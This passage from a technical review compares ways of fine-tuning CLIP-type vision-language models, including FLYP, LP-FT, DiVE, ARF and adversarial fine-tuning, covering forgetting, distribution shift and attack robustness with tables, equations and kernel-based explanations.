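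They mention this in a single sentence and give no scores for the contrastive runs, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also measured accuracy on the target tasks, not on the ImageNet shifts. Cross-entropy could plausibly do better here because it trains only the distinction between classes, which is what the test measures. The contrastive loss rewards matching everything in a caption, and a web caption for a photo of a car may describe the background, the photographer or the price as well as the car's model.

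## Is matching the loss enough, or must the training data match too?

FLYP keeps CLIP's pretraining loss but trains on stock captions instead of varied web text. Most of the evidence suggests that keeping the loss is not enough to protect CLIP's other abilities when the captions change. FLYP's contrastive loss helps keep the image and text encoders aligned, but the image features deteriorate about as much as with cross-entropy, or more. Richer captions prevent part of the damage, and directly limiting how far the embeddings move prevents most of it.

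### Forgetting outside the task

A fine-tuned CLIP can do badly on an unrelated dataset for two reasons. Its image features may no longer separate the classes, or they may separate them but no longer line up with the text embeddings. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, measured the first problem on its own. They call it concept forgetting and define it, for a dataset $D$ that the model wasn't fine-tuned on, as

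$$\Delta_{\mathrm{LP}}(D)=A_{\mathrm{LP}}(\theta,D)-A_{\mathrm{LP}}(\theta_0,D)$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{LP}}$ is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on $D$ with features from either the fine-tuned encoder $\theta$ or the pretrained encoder $\theta_0$. A negative value means the features have become less useful for $D$.

The team fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ten datasets, one at a time, and probed each resulting model on seven or eight of the others. They compared six existing methods and then added their own, LDIFS. These are averages over the ten tasks:

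| Method | Loss | Accuracy on the fine-tuned task (%) | Change on other datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLYP | Contrastive | 92.2 | −5.1 |
| FLYP's cross-entropy version | Cross-entropy | 91.7 | −3.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning, zero-shot head | Cross-entropy | 91.9 | −4.4 |
| LP-FT | Cross-entropy | 91.6 | −2.6 |
| L2-SP, zero-shot head | Cross-entropy plus weight penalty | 90.8 | −1.6 |
| L2-SP, probed head | Cross-entropy plus weight penalty | 90.7 | +0.3 |
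| LDIFS, probed head | Cross-entropy plus feature penalty | 91.7 | +0.9 |

FLYP forgot the most on average, and it came last of the six existing methods on seven of the ten tasks. The comparison with its cross-entropy version is the most direct test of the loss, because both methods train both encoders. The cross-entropy version forgot less on every task except car models, where FLYP forgot almost nothing.

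This seems to conflict with Suzuki and colleagues' finding that FLYP kept far more zero-shot accuracy than standard fine-tuning after training on ImageNet. But Mukhoti and colleagues, also using ViT-B/16, found that the two methods lost almost the same probe accuracy after ImageNet, about 2.9 points each. The comparison is rough because the test datasets differ, but it suggests that FLYP's advantage is that training both encoders together helps preserve the link between images and text.

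LDIFS penalises changes in the features of the training images:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Phi_\theta(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\|^2$$

The vector $\Phi$ joins features from several layers of the network, because preserving only the last layer didn't work well. Starting from a probed head, LDIFS slightly improved the average accuracy on other datasets in eight of the ten cases. It used a task head, cross-entropy and no data beyond the fine-tuning set, so preventing this kind of forgetting doesn't require the pretraining loss or pretraining-like data.

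### Captions that describe more than the class

Han, Lin and colleagues blame FLYP's captions for the damage in *Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models* (2024). Web captions mention many details besides the class, so CLIP's features have to represent them. When every zebra photo has the same caption, training pulls their features towards a single point and does nothing to preserve those details.

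Their method, ARF, adds two more sets of image-text pairs to FLYP and applies the contrastive loss to each:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{class\ names}}+L_{\mathrm{generated}}+L_{\mathrm{retrieved}}$$

For the generated set, the captioning model BLIP2 describes each training image. For the retrieved set, the team searches CC3M, about three million captioned web images, for the caption most similar to each training image, then trains on that caption and its original web image. For a photo labelled "meerkat", BLIP2 generates the caption "A meerkat standing on a dirty road". The retrieved pair shows a pregnant meerkat resting in the sand.

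| Training text, added to ImageNet images | ImageNet (%) | Five ImageNet shifts (%) | Ten other datasets, zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot CLIP) | 68.3 | 58.4 | 66.6 |
| Class names only (FLYP) | 82.6 | 59.4 | 48.6 |
| Class names and generated captions | 82.6 | 60.7 | 54.3 |
| Class names and retrieved web pairs | 82.6 | 60.2 | 53.6 |
| All three (ARF) | 82.7 | 61.3 | 55.6 |

Every fine-tuned model in the table uses the same kind of loss, so the gains come from the added pairs. Generated captions bring in no new images, yet they gained 5.7 points on the other datasets, slightly more than the 5.0 from real web pairs. Together the two additions gained only 7.0, so their effects seem to largely overlap. ARF still recovered well under half of the 18 points that FLYP lost. The ablation also has no run that uses the extra training for more class-name captions, so it doesn't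 show how much of the gain comes from the wording.

Training on data like the original pretraining data is a form of replay, a standard technique for reducing forgetting. Suzuki and colleagues added CC3M pairs to FLYP on the two WILDS tasks. This raised average accuracy on the ten other datasets from 45.1% to 63.0% after fine-tuning on FMoW, and from 51.0% to 62.3% after fine-tuning on iWildCam. But OOD scores on the two tasks changed by at most 0.2 points, and the ID score on iWildCam fell from 52.2 to 48.5. Replay therefore preserved CLIP's general ability without making it more robust to new cameras or later satellite images.

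Longer captions also don't ensure that a model learns from the extra words. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six CLIP-type models on ImageNet and tested whether they could identify a class from a list of its attributes, without its name. Median accuracy was 29.9% before fine-tuning, 32.2% after training with names alone and 28.1% after training with names and attributes in one caption. The name is enough to match an image to its caption, so a model can ignore the rest. In one model trained on birds, replacing the name in a test caption cut accuracy by at least 73 points, while replacing the attributes cut it by no more than about 11.

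When Onda and colleagues encoded attributes separately from the name and randomly dropped the name's contribution during training, the median rose to 44.6%. The loss works only if the model can't match the captions from the class name alone.

### Keeping the embeddings in place

Suzuki and colleagues' own method, DiVE, also uses CC3M, but it doesn't train the model to match those images with their captions. It records how far each embedding has moved since pretraining. For a reference image $x$ and its caption $t$, the movements are

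$$u(x)=f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x),\qquad v(t)=g_\phi(t)-g_{\phi_0}(t)$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ is the text encoder. If every embedding moved by the same vector, the distances between them would stay exactly as they were. DiVE adds two penalties to FLYP's loss to push the model towards this. One pulls every movement towards a running average $m$, and the other pulls each image's movement towards that of its caption:

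$$L=L_{\mathrm{FLYP}}+\lambda\left(\overline{\|u-m\|^2+\|v-m\|^2}+\overline{\|u-v\|^2}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over a batch of reference pairs.

The team measured how well each model preserved its pretrained geometry by computing the distances between all pairs of embeddings from a captioned photo set, before and after fine-tuning, and correlating the two sets. A score of 1 would mean that the relative distances hadn't changed. FLYP scored 0.825, FLYP with replay 0.850 and DiVE 0.981. DiVE scored about 0.98 with either of its penalties alone.

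The zero-shot results after fine-tuning on ImageNet follow the same order:

| Accuracy (%) | Pretrained | FLYP | ARF | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 88.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Flowers | 71.0 | 39.7 | 46.4 | 66.0 |
| Food | 88.5 | 63.3 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 65.3 | 52.6 | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| DTD (textures) | 44.7 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 47.0 |
| Aircraft | 24.3 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 22.1 |
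| Cars | 64.7 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 55.5 |
| Pets | 89.0 | 77.2 | 83.1 | 88.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 55.3 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 51.4 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 68.7 | 59.0 | 64.6 | 68.9 |
| **Average** | 66.0 | 49.5 | 55.6 | 63.7 |

FLYP reduced accuracy most on fine-grained categories such as flowers, cars and aircraft, and hardly at all on Caltech's everyday objects, which are more like ImageNet's. DiVE kept accuracy within 2.3 points of the pretrained model's average. It also averaged 63.2% on the ImageNet shifts, compared with FLYP's 59.5%, so in this case the same constraint improved both kinds of generalisation.

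DiVE depends on reference data, but a smaller set may be enough. With 8,000 reference pairs instead of three million, it averaged 55.2% on the ten datasets, about the same as ARF with the full set. With 118,000 pairs, it averaged 62.2%.

Suzuki and colleagues argue that allowing a shared movement gives the model more freedom than requiring no movement. In their comparison with DiVE, SnD, which penalises any movement of the reference images, averaged 54.4%. But SnD's geometry score was only 0.847, so at the penalty strength they used, it allowed more distortion than DiVE. A stronger penalty raised the score and the zero-shot accuracy but severely lowered ImageNet accuracy. SnD also constrains only the images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the shared movement or the constraint on text made the difference. The movements under DiVE averaged only about a thousandth of an embedding's length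 or less.

All of DiVE's runs include the contrastive loss, so they don't test whether the penalties work without it. A related method does work without that loss. *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models* (Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned image encoders with a new classifier and cross-entropy, while penalising changes to the weights and to the embeddings of generic ImageNet photos. The training used no text, but the models kept their ability to match images with captions.

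Two of their findings differ from earlier ones. Penalising the weights alone didn't preserve performance on other domains, although L2-SP had worked well for Mukhoti and colleagues. Reference images similar to the fine-tuning data, the kind that ARF retrieves, did harm, while unrelated images helped. Their task was different, retrieving unseen products or species, but the result is a reason not to assume that replay data closer to the task is always better.

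### Adversarial training separates the loss from the data

Research on adversarial attacks compares loss and data more directly. In these experiments, an attacker can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too small to notice, the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 on 14 datasets falls from 62.0% to 2.4%.

Adversarial fine-tuning trains the image encoder on attacked images:

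$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta)\right]$$

The inner step looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer step updates the encoder to lower the loss on the changed image. Three methods differ mainly in their choice of $L$ and of training data:

- TeCoA, the standard method, uses ImageNet and cross-entropy over the text embeddings of its class names.
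- FARE uses ImageNet images without labels or text. Its loss is the squared distance between the attacked image's embedding and the one that the original CLIP gives the clean image.
- AdvFLYP uses CLIP's contrastive loss on one million image-caption pairs from the web, and chooses the changes for a whole batch jointly. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models*.

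They also ran FLYP's contrastive loss on ImageNet with class-name captions. The last column averages scores across three attack algorithms, and FLYP's figure is the mean of its three reported scores.

| Method | Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | None | 62.0 | 2.4 |
| FARE | ImageNet images, no text | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| TeCoA | ImageNet, class names | 51.4 | 33.0 |
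| FLYP's loss | ImageNet, class names | 51.7 | 32.1 |
| AdvFLYP | Web images and captions | 54.3 | 35.6 |
| TeCoA with a penalty (PMG-AFT) | ImageNet, class names | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP with two penalties | Web images and captions | 55.8 | 38.4 |

Switching from cross-entropy to the contrastive loss on ImageNet lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Keeping the contrastive loss and switching to web data raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points and clean accuracy by 2.6. Changing the loss alone didn't help, so the data accounted for the whole gain. The contrastive loss is still useful for training on web captions, which TeCoA's form of cross-entropy can't use because they don't fall into classes.

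The penalties matter about as much as the training data. PMG-AFT penalises the model for departing from the original CLIP's predictions, and adding this penalty alone brought TeCoA within a point of AdvFLYP.

FARE kept most of CLIP's clean accuracy because its loss keeps embeddings near their original positions, but it was much less robust. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) attributes this kind of weakness to training without text. Real attacks push an image's embedding away from the text embedding of its correct class, and FARE's training doesn't specifically target that direction.

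AdvFLYP's gains were uneven. Under attack, it scored 23.8% on cars, compared with 13.1% for TeCoA, but only 5.2% on EuroSAT's satellite images, compared with 14.1% for TeCoA. It also needs a lot of data. When the version with penalties was trained on 100,000 web pairs instead of a million, its score on AutoAttack, the strongest of the three attacks, fell from 37.7% to 31.8%. That was lower than PMG-AFT's score with ImageNet.

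### Richer captions or web images?

Web pairs differ from labelled ImageNet photos in both their images and their text. To separate the effects of these two differences, Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model describe every ImageNet training image in up to 50 words, then ran adversarial training with the contrastive loss and both penalties on the image-caption pairs. Under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT with class names scored 33.9%, while training on captioned ImageNet scored 36.9% and training on web pairs scored 37.7%.

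Captions on the same ImageNet photos accounted for about four fifths of the total gain, although Xing and colleagues emphasise the advantage of web data. The step to captions also changes the loss and adds a second penalty, but neither seems to explain the gain. With class names, the contrastive loss did slightly worse than cross-entropy, and adding the second penalty to PMG-AFT changed nothing. Much of the web data's benefit therefore seems to come from its descriptive text, which a captioning model can supply without any pretraining data.

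Waseda and colleagues found that detailed captions of ImageNet photos improved robustness, probably because training against attacks on the class name leaves much of an image's other content untested. Those attacks lowered an image's average similarity to its class name from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered its similarity to a full caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. Attacks on the caption lowered the caption similarity to 0.100. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) also reports better robustness across 16 datasets when richer descriptions guide the attacks.

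The AdvFLYP experiments also show that matching pretraining more closely can lower accuracy. Unlike CLIP's pretraining, AdvFLYP freezes the text encoder. When Xing and colleagues trained it as well, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.7% to 33.9% and clean accuracy fell by 2 points. In FLYP's ablations, by contrast, freezing the text encoder lowered performance. The results may differ because only the images are attacked in AdvFLYP, so the image encoder benefits more from fixed text embeddings.

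### When the loss and the data both match

Without attacks, fine-tuning on real web pairs seems to harm the model less than fine-tuning on ImageNet. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 100,000 clean examples of each kind. Average accuracy on the 14 datasets rose from 62.0% to 62.1% with web pairs and fell to 60.5% with ImageNet.

But continuing contrastive training on web data can make CLIP worse. In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on 12 million filtered image-text pairs from the web with a standard CLIP training program. Average accuracy on ImageNet and its variants fell from 57.7% to 55.0%. They saw the same early drop when they trained a model on its own pretraining data, so a difference in data can't be the whole cause.

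Mehta and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning restores the model's weights but not the optimiser's state. AdamW therefore starts without good estimates of the past-gradient averages it uses, and its poor first updates damage an already well-trained model. To avoid this, they first run five epochs with the weights frozen to estimate these averages, and then begin training.

With a modified contrastive loss that stops pushing pairs apart once they differ by a set margin, accuracy was 54.9% without the recovered averages of gradients and squared gradients, and 59.5% with them. Both runs used the same loss and data, but only the model trained with the recovered averages did better than the original CLIP, while the other did worse.

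## Why might matching the objective help?

CLIP can get worse even when its loss and data both match pretraining, so matching can't be protective in itself. The best-supported of several proposed explanations for why it sometimes helps is that a model that can already do the task needs to change less. This explains why random heads do harm, but not why contrastive fine-tuning (FLYP) often beats standard fine-tuning from a zero-shot head, since a model with that head can already do the task too.

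### A better starting head

Suppose an image has features $z$, and the head $W$ has one row of weights $w_c$ for each class. Let $p$ be the predicted probabilities and $y$ a vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_z L = W^\top(p-y)=\sum_c (p_c-y_c)\,w_c$$

Gradient descent changes the encoder so that the features move the opposite way, towards the right class's weights and away from the others.

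Given a zebra photo and the classes zebra, horse and truck, an untrained head assigns each class a probability of about a third, so training moves the features along $0.67\,w_{\text{zebra}}-0.33\,w_{\text{horse}}-0.33\,w_{\text{truck}}$. The head's weights $w$ are random, so this direction is unrelated to what zebras look like. A trained head might assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, which would move the features along $0.10\,w_{\text{zebra}}-0.09\,w_{\text{horse}}-0.01\,w_{\text{truck}}$. These coefficients are about a sixth as large overall, and nearly all of the movement separates zebras from horses, because horse is the only wrong class the head considers likely enough to matter.

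If matching the objective helped only by avoiding a random head, any working head would protect the encoder, whatever the fine-tuning loss. Consistent with this, LP-FT outperformed fine-tuning from a random head in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. But the standard fine-tuning baseline for CLIP already starts from a working zero-shot head, and it still lost accuracy on the ImageNet shifts in Goyal and colleagues' experiments.

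Nam and colleagues, who developed Lipsum-FT, tested the starting head directly. They fine-tuned CLIP with cross-entropy from three different heads, on ImageNet and on DomainNet's photographs, and measured accuracy on four shifts of each. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts | DomainNet photos | Other DomainNet styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP, no fine-tuning | 68.2 | 59.3 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
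| Linear probing only | 78.6 | 54.4 | 86.0 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, head of zeros | 83.1 | 55.6 | 87.7 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuning, probed head (LP-FT) | 82.1 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning, zero-shot head | 82.8 | 57.1 | 88.5 | 54.7 |

The zero-shot head did best under distribution shift and the probed head did worst, in both a smaller and a larger CLIP model. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because LP-FT did reduce how far the features moved. In all six comparisons, LP-FT ended with slightly lower OOD accuracy than the probe it started from. A head that fits the training data well can therefore be a poor starting point if it is less robust than the text embeddings it replaces.

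This finding also conflicts with earlier results for LP-FT. On the same four ImageNet shifts, Goyal and colleagues' LP-FT model averaged 60.9%, nearly 8 points higher, with about the same ImageNet accuracy. Differences in training settings are the most likely cause.

The head of zeros is interesting too. In Kumar and colleagues' theory it is as bad a start as small random weights, yet here it beat the probed head. The gradient formula suggests why. When $W=0$, the features don't move at all on the first step, while the first update to the head (with plain gradient descent) is

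$$\Delta w_c \propto \sum_i \left(y_{ic}-\tfrac{1}{C}\right)z_i$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Each class's weights become the sum of its own images' features minus a share of everyone's. After one step the head is already a crude classifier built from pretrained features, so it never pushes the encoder in random directions.

Two more findings from Nam and colleagues suggest that the starting head is only part of the problem. Raising the learning rate or training for longer kept improving accuracy on the training distribution while lowering it under distribution shift. A bad head should do most of its harm early, before it improves, so some of the damage must have another cause. On DomainNet, fine-tuning also changed the features of the shifted images more than those of the photographs, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

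Random heads don't always do harm. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with frozen probes on models of brain recordings. Fine-tuning did worse than the probe in 28 of 109 conditions, but the results depended heavily on the model. EEGPT got worse in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average over all 24, while CBraMod improved in 19 of 25 with the same procedure. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to random heads but didn't test a better head.

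### Small, nearly linear changes

A good starting point may also help by keeping the model close to its pretrained state throughout training. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked why a model with 100 million weights doesn't badly overfit a few dozen examples. They studied prompt-based fine-tuning, where the model reads a film review followed by "It was" and a blank, and its scores for "great" and "terrible" serve as the class scores.

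They say that training shows kernel behaviour if two approximations hold for any input $x$:

- **Linearization.** Each step changes the output by about $\nabla f(x;\theta_{t-1})\cdot(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$, so the network acts like a linear function of its weights.
- **Fixed features.** The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_t)$ stays close to its pretrained value $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$.

A step of size $\eta$ on a training example $x'$ then changes the output for another input $x$ by

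$$\Delta f(x)\approx-\eta\,\chi(x')\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\langle\nabla f(x;\theta_0),\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\rangle$$

Here $\chi$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which for cross-entropy is the same $p-y$ as before. $K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much learning from one example changes the model's output on another. The pretrained weights determine $K$ before fine-tuning starts.

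Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if $\chi$ shrinks to zero as the pretrained network gets wider, so that an infinitely wide model would solve the task before any fine-tuning. They prove that, under some technical conditions on the network, prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour. If the model is already nearly right, small changes to many weights are enough. A task with a random head can never be natural, because the model's initial predictions are random at any width.

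They tested this with RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Replacing fine-tuning with the fixed kernel gave comparable accuracy on 12 tasks, and eight of those consistently showed kernel behaviour. They chose the thresholds by hand. On one film-review task with 16 examples per class, the kernel scored 88.3% and fine-tuning scored 89.0%.

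Keeping the word-prediction layer didn't bring the kernel close to fine-tuning when the prompt made little sense. For TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, the prompt was only a colon. The kernel scored 56.0% and fine-tuning 80.3%, so fine-tuning had to change the model a lot more. Adding a new head also widened the gap, to as much as 16 points on tasks where it was 3 with a prompt. Malladi and colleagues had first set that head by linear probing, so random weights can't be the reason.

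None of these experiments measured OOD accuracy, so the connection to robustness is an inference. If fine-tuning examples have little effect on an unusual input through $K$, the model's answer on that input stays close to the pretrained one, which helps only if the pretrained answer was good.

If this account is right, matching the objective should help CLIP most on tasks where the zero-shot model is already good. Zero-shot CLIP scores highest on ImageNet, then FMoW, then iWildCam, and FLYP's OOD leads over standard fine-tuning followed the same order. But this is only three tasks. Standard fine-tuning from the zero-shot head also starts from exactly the same predictions as FLYP, so good zero-shot performance gives no reason to prefer one loss to the other.

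### Why a larger head moves the features less

*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* uses the same kernel to explain LP-FT. For a head $V$ on features $\phi(x)$, Tomihari and Sato approximate fine-tuning by one pass over the data. The features change by

$$\Delta\phi(x)=\eta\sum_i K_\phi(x,x_i)\,V^\top(y_i-p_i)$$

where $K_\phi$ is the encoder's own kernel. Multiplying by $V$ gives the resulting change in the class scores:

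$$\Delta f_{\text{encoder}}(x)=\eta\sum_i V K_\phi(x,x_i)\,V^\top(y_i-p_i)$$

The head appears once in the first equation and twice in the second, so doubling its weights doubles the change in the features but quadruples the change in the scores. The encoder then needs to move the features only half as far to produce the same change in scores.

Linear probing makes the head's weights much larger. On CB, a small language-inference dataset, their norm grew from 0.95 to 24.8 with probing but only to 0.96 with ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE, a similar dataset, probing raised it from 0.78 to 31.0. Once the weights point in the right direction, scaling them up makes predictions more confident, which lowers the cross-entropy loss further. Full fine-tuning can usually fit the training set, after which the gradient fades, but a probe usually can't, so its weights keep growing.

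Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the heads before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, which is good evidence that the head's size matters as well as its direction. At equal sizes, LP-FT still changed the features less than fine-tuning from a random head, so the better starting predictions matter too. LP-FT's disadvantage is overconfidence. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for fine-tuning alone. Temperature scaling reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively.

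This may also help explain why CLIP's temperature matters so much. Dividing the similarities by $\tau$ is equivalent to making every text embedding $1/\tau$ times longer, which is about 14 times at $\tau=0.07$ and 100 times at $\tau=0.01$. Wang and colleagues found that further contrastive training harmed CLIP at $\tau=0.07$ and improved it at $\tau=0.01$. A larger effective head would produce that result, although they attribute it to how the loss weights easy and hard pairs.

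A large head isn't safe in general, though. In Anguita and colleagues' theory, a new head that is too large keeps fine-tuning from using what the network learned in pretraining. They also find that the relative scale of the layers matters, and that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network both reuse and refine its features. Boursier and Flammarion describe a case where the head trains much faster than the encoder and puts large weights on features that pretraining left almost unused. These weights amplify the gradients of those features, which then grow much faster than the pretrained ones change. Both theories concern networks with a task head, so they don't explain the contrastive loss.

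### Learning to tell one cow from another

The contrastive loss may have its own advantages. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares it with supervised learning in a simple linear model. In the paper's example, most photos of cows include grass. Grass looks much the same everywhere, while cows vary in shape and colour, so an ordinary classifier relies more on the grass than on the cow.

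CLIP's loss has to match each cow photo with its own caption and not with the captions of other cows. That rewards features that vary within the class. In the linear model, an image's similarity to the text for its class works out at approximately

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{cow}}+(2q-1)\,z_{\text{grass}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the cow feature and $q$ is how often the background matches the class in training. With $\sigma^2=1$, the cow gets a weight of 2 and the grass at most 1. On photos where the background doesn't match, supervised learning is right at most a third of the time and the contrastive model about 69%.

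Xue and colleagues describe a second benefit, which is that details in one class's captions can help the model learn another class. If every photo labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. Unlike the label "wolf", a caption that mentions bare trees behind a wolf can correct this.

Both benefits depend on captions that describe the image. If the captions don't mention how the cows vary, the $\sigma^2$ in the cow's weight disappears and the two weights become almost equal. Xue and colleagues' formula then gives about 50% accuracy on the mismatched photos, down from 69%. In their second model, captions that are only labels give no gain in robustness. This matches their experiments on captioned photographs, where replacing the captions with labels made the models less robust under ImageNet's shifts. In a separate experiment, leaving same-class pairs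 out of the loss also made the models less robust.

The theory covers contrastive training from scratch with linear encoders and a simplified loss, not fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP. If its logic carries over, FLYP should gain little from within-class contrast, because its captions describe only the class. When two zebra photos have the same caption, the model can't use it to tell them apart. Random templates don't help, because the choice between "a photo of a zebra" and "a painting of a zebra" doesn't depend on the image. This would explain why FLYP did equally well with one template and with 80. It also fits Han and colleagues' finding that adding machine-written descriptions to FLYP improved OOD accuracy. So within-class contrast is a good explanation for why detailed captions help, but it doesn't explain FLYP's lead over cross-entropy well.

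### Keeping images and text aligned

FLYP trains both encoders together, which could matter because CLIP's zero-shot classifier depends on the angles between image and text embeddings. Suppose fine-tuning rotated every image embedding $u$ by the same matrix $Q$. The distances between images would stay the same, and a new linear probe would work as well as before. But the similarity $u\cdot w$ between an image and a text embedding $w$ would become $(Qu)\cdot w$, so the zero-shot classifier could fail. If the text embeddings were rotated by $Q$ too, the similarities would stay the same, since $(Qu)\cdot(Qw)=u\cdot w$.

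*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) tested this kind of change inside a network by applying orthogonal transformations (rotations or reflections) to the activations. These kept all the distances between activations but changed their orientation for later layers. The effects on behaviour varied with the model's state, so keeping the distances didn't guarantee that the model would behave the same way.

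FLYP trains both encoders, so the text embeddings can adjust as the image features change. This could explain why FLYP kept more of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy than standard fine-tuning did after training on ImageNet, even though both methods damaged the image features to a similar degree.

Nam and colleagues measured the alignment directly. They generated 10,000 random strings of text and computed how much fine-tuning changed their similarity to images:

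$$\mathrm{EnergyGap}=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\left(f_\theta(x)\cdot g(t)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot g(t)\right)^2\right]$$

where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the frozen text encoder. Across several fine-tuning methods, a larger gap went with lower OOD accuracy relative to ID accuracy.

The correlation alone doesn't show that misalignment causes the loss, because a model that changes more in any respect will probably have a larger gap. But Lipsum-FT penalises this gap during training, and it averaged 59.1% on the other DomainNet styles, compared with 54.7% for standard fine-tuning from the zero-shot head and 58.3% for zero-shot CLIP. Accuracy on photographs also rose slightly. Random strings worked better than a fixed set of texts describing an image's context, which suggests that it's worth preserving the alignment in general and not only for the task.

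Lipsum-FT uses cross-entropy and never trains the text encoder, so keeping images and text aligned seems to matter more than using the pretraining loss.

### When the scores are wrong but the features are fine

Some apparent forgetting comes from the head alone. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned classifiers on half of their original classes, using images in a new style such as sketches, and then tested them on all the classes. For ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

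Assigning each image to the class with the closest average features tests whether the features themselves had got worse, because it ignores the head. By this measure, accuracy on the missing classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%. The encoder had learned about sketches in general, which helped with objects it hadn't seen sketched.

The problem was the scores. If $U$ is the set of missing classes, the probability of any class $c$ in it splits into two factors:

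$$p(c\mid x)=p(U\mid x)\times p(c\mid x,U)$$

The first factor collapsed, so the model almost always picked one of the fine-tuning classes. The second factor, for choosing among the missing classes, improved slightly and then held steady.

A class missing from the fine-tuning data is never the correct label, so with cross-entropy loss, each training image changes that class's weights by $-\eta\,p_c z$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $p_c$ is the class's predicted probability and $z$ is the image's feature vector. This lowers the class's score on similar images. Mai and colleagues found that the weights of all the missing classes moved in nearly the same direction, so their scores fell together and their order stayed much the same.

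Adding one constant to the scores of all the missing classes should therefore undo much of the damage, and it did:

| Accuracy on missing classes (%) | ImageNet-R and Sketch | Office-Home | Eight tasks with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.8 | 65.5 | 57.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Constant estimated from training data | 30.5 | 44.9 | 48.2 |
| Best constant, chosen on test data | 47.6 | 66.9 | 62.8 |

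Office-Home contains pictures of household and office objects in four styles. The estimated constant lowered accuracy on the fine-tuned classes by only about one percentage point. A second way of estimating the constant restored more of the missing classes but could overcorrect, lowering overall accuracy on the CLIP tasks from 62.8% to 57.4%.

The CLIP models started from the zero-shot head and trained with cross-entropy, so even a good head can develop this bias. FLYP might avoid some of it, because names that never appear in a batch are never wrong answers in its loss. But cross-entropy over only the fine-tuned classes would avoid it in the same way. Mai and colleagues didn't test a contrastive loss.

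On Office-Home, fine-tuning with the pretrained head frozen lowered nearest-average accuracy on the missing classes from 73.7% to 69.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 75.8%. Mai and colleagues suggest that training pushes down the missing classes' scores either way, so when the head is frozen, the features have to change instead. This may partly explain why freezing FLYP's text encoder reduced its accuracy.

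Mai and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Mukhoti and colleagues, who found damage to CLIP's features, but the tests differ. Mai and colleagues' missing classes share a style with the training images, so learning that style helps with both the trained and the missing classes. Mukhoti and colleagues tested unrelated datasets, which may share nothing useful with the training images. The optimiser also matters. With SGD, features for the missing classes improved under a wide range of settings, but with Adam and similar methods they improved only when the learning rate was small.

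Biased scores also can't explain most of the losses on the ImageNet shifts, because the test classes all appear in training and adding the same constant to every score wouldn't change any prediction.

### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better starting head | Any working head protects the encoder | LP-FT usually beats a random head | CLIP loses OOD accuracy even from a zero-shot head |
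| Small, nearly linear change | Matching helps most when the model can almost do the task | Kernel behaviour on 8 of 14 language tasks | No OOD tests, and a zero-shot head has the same advantage |
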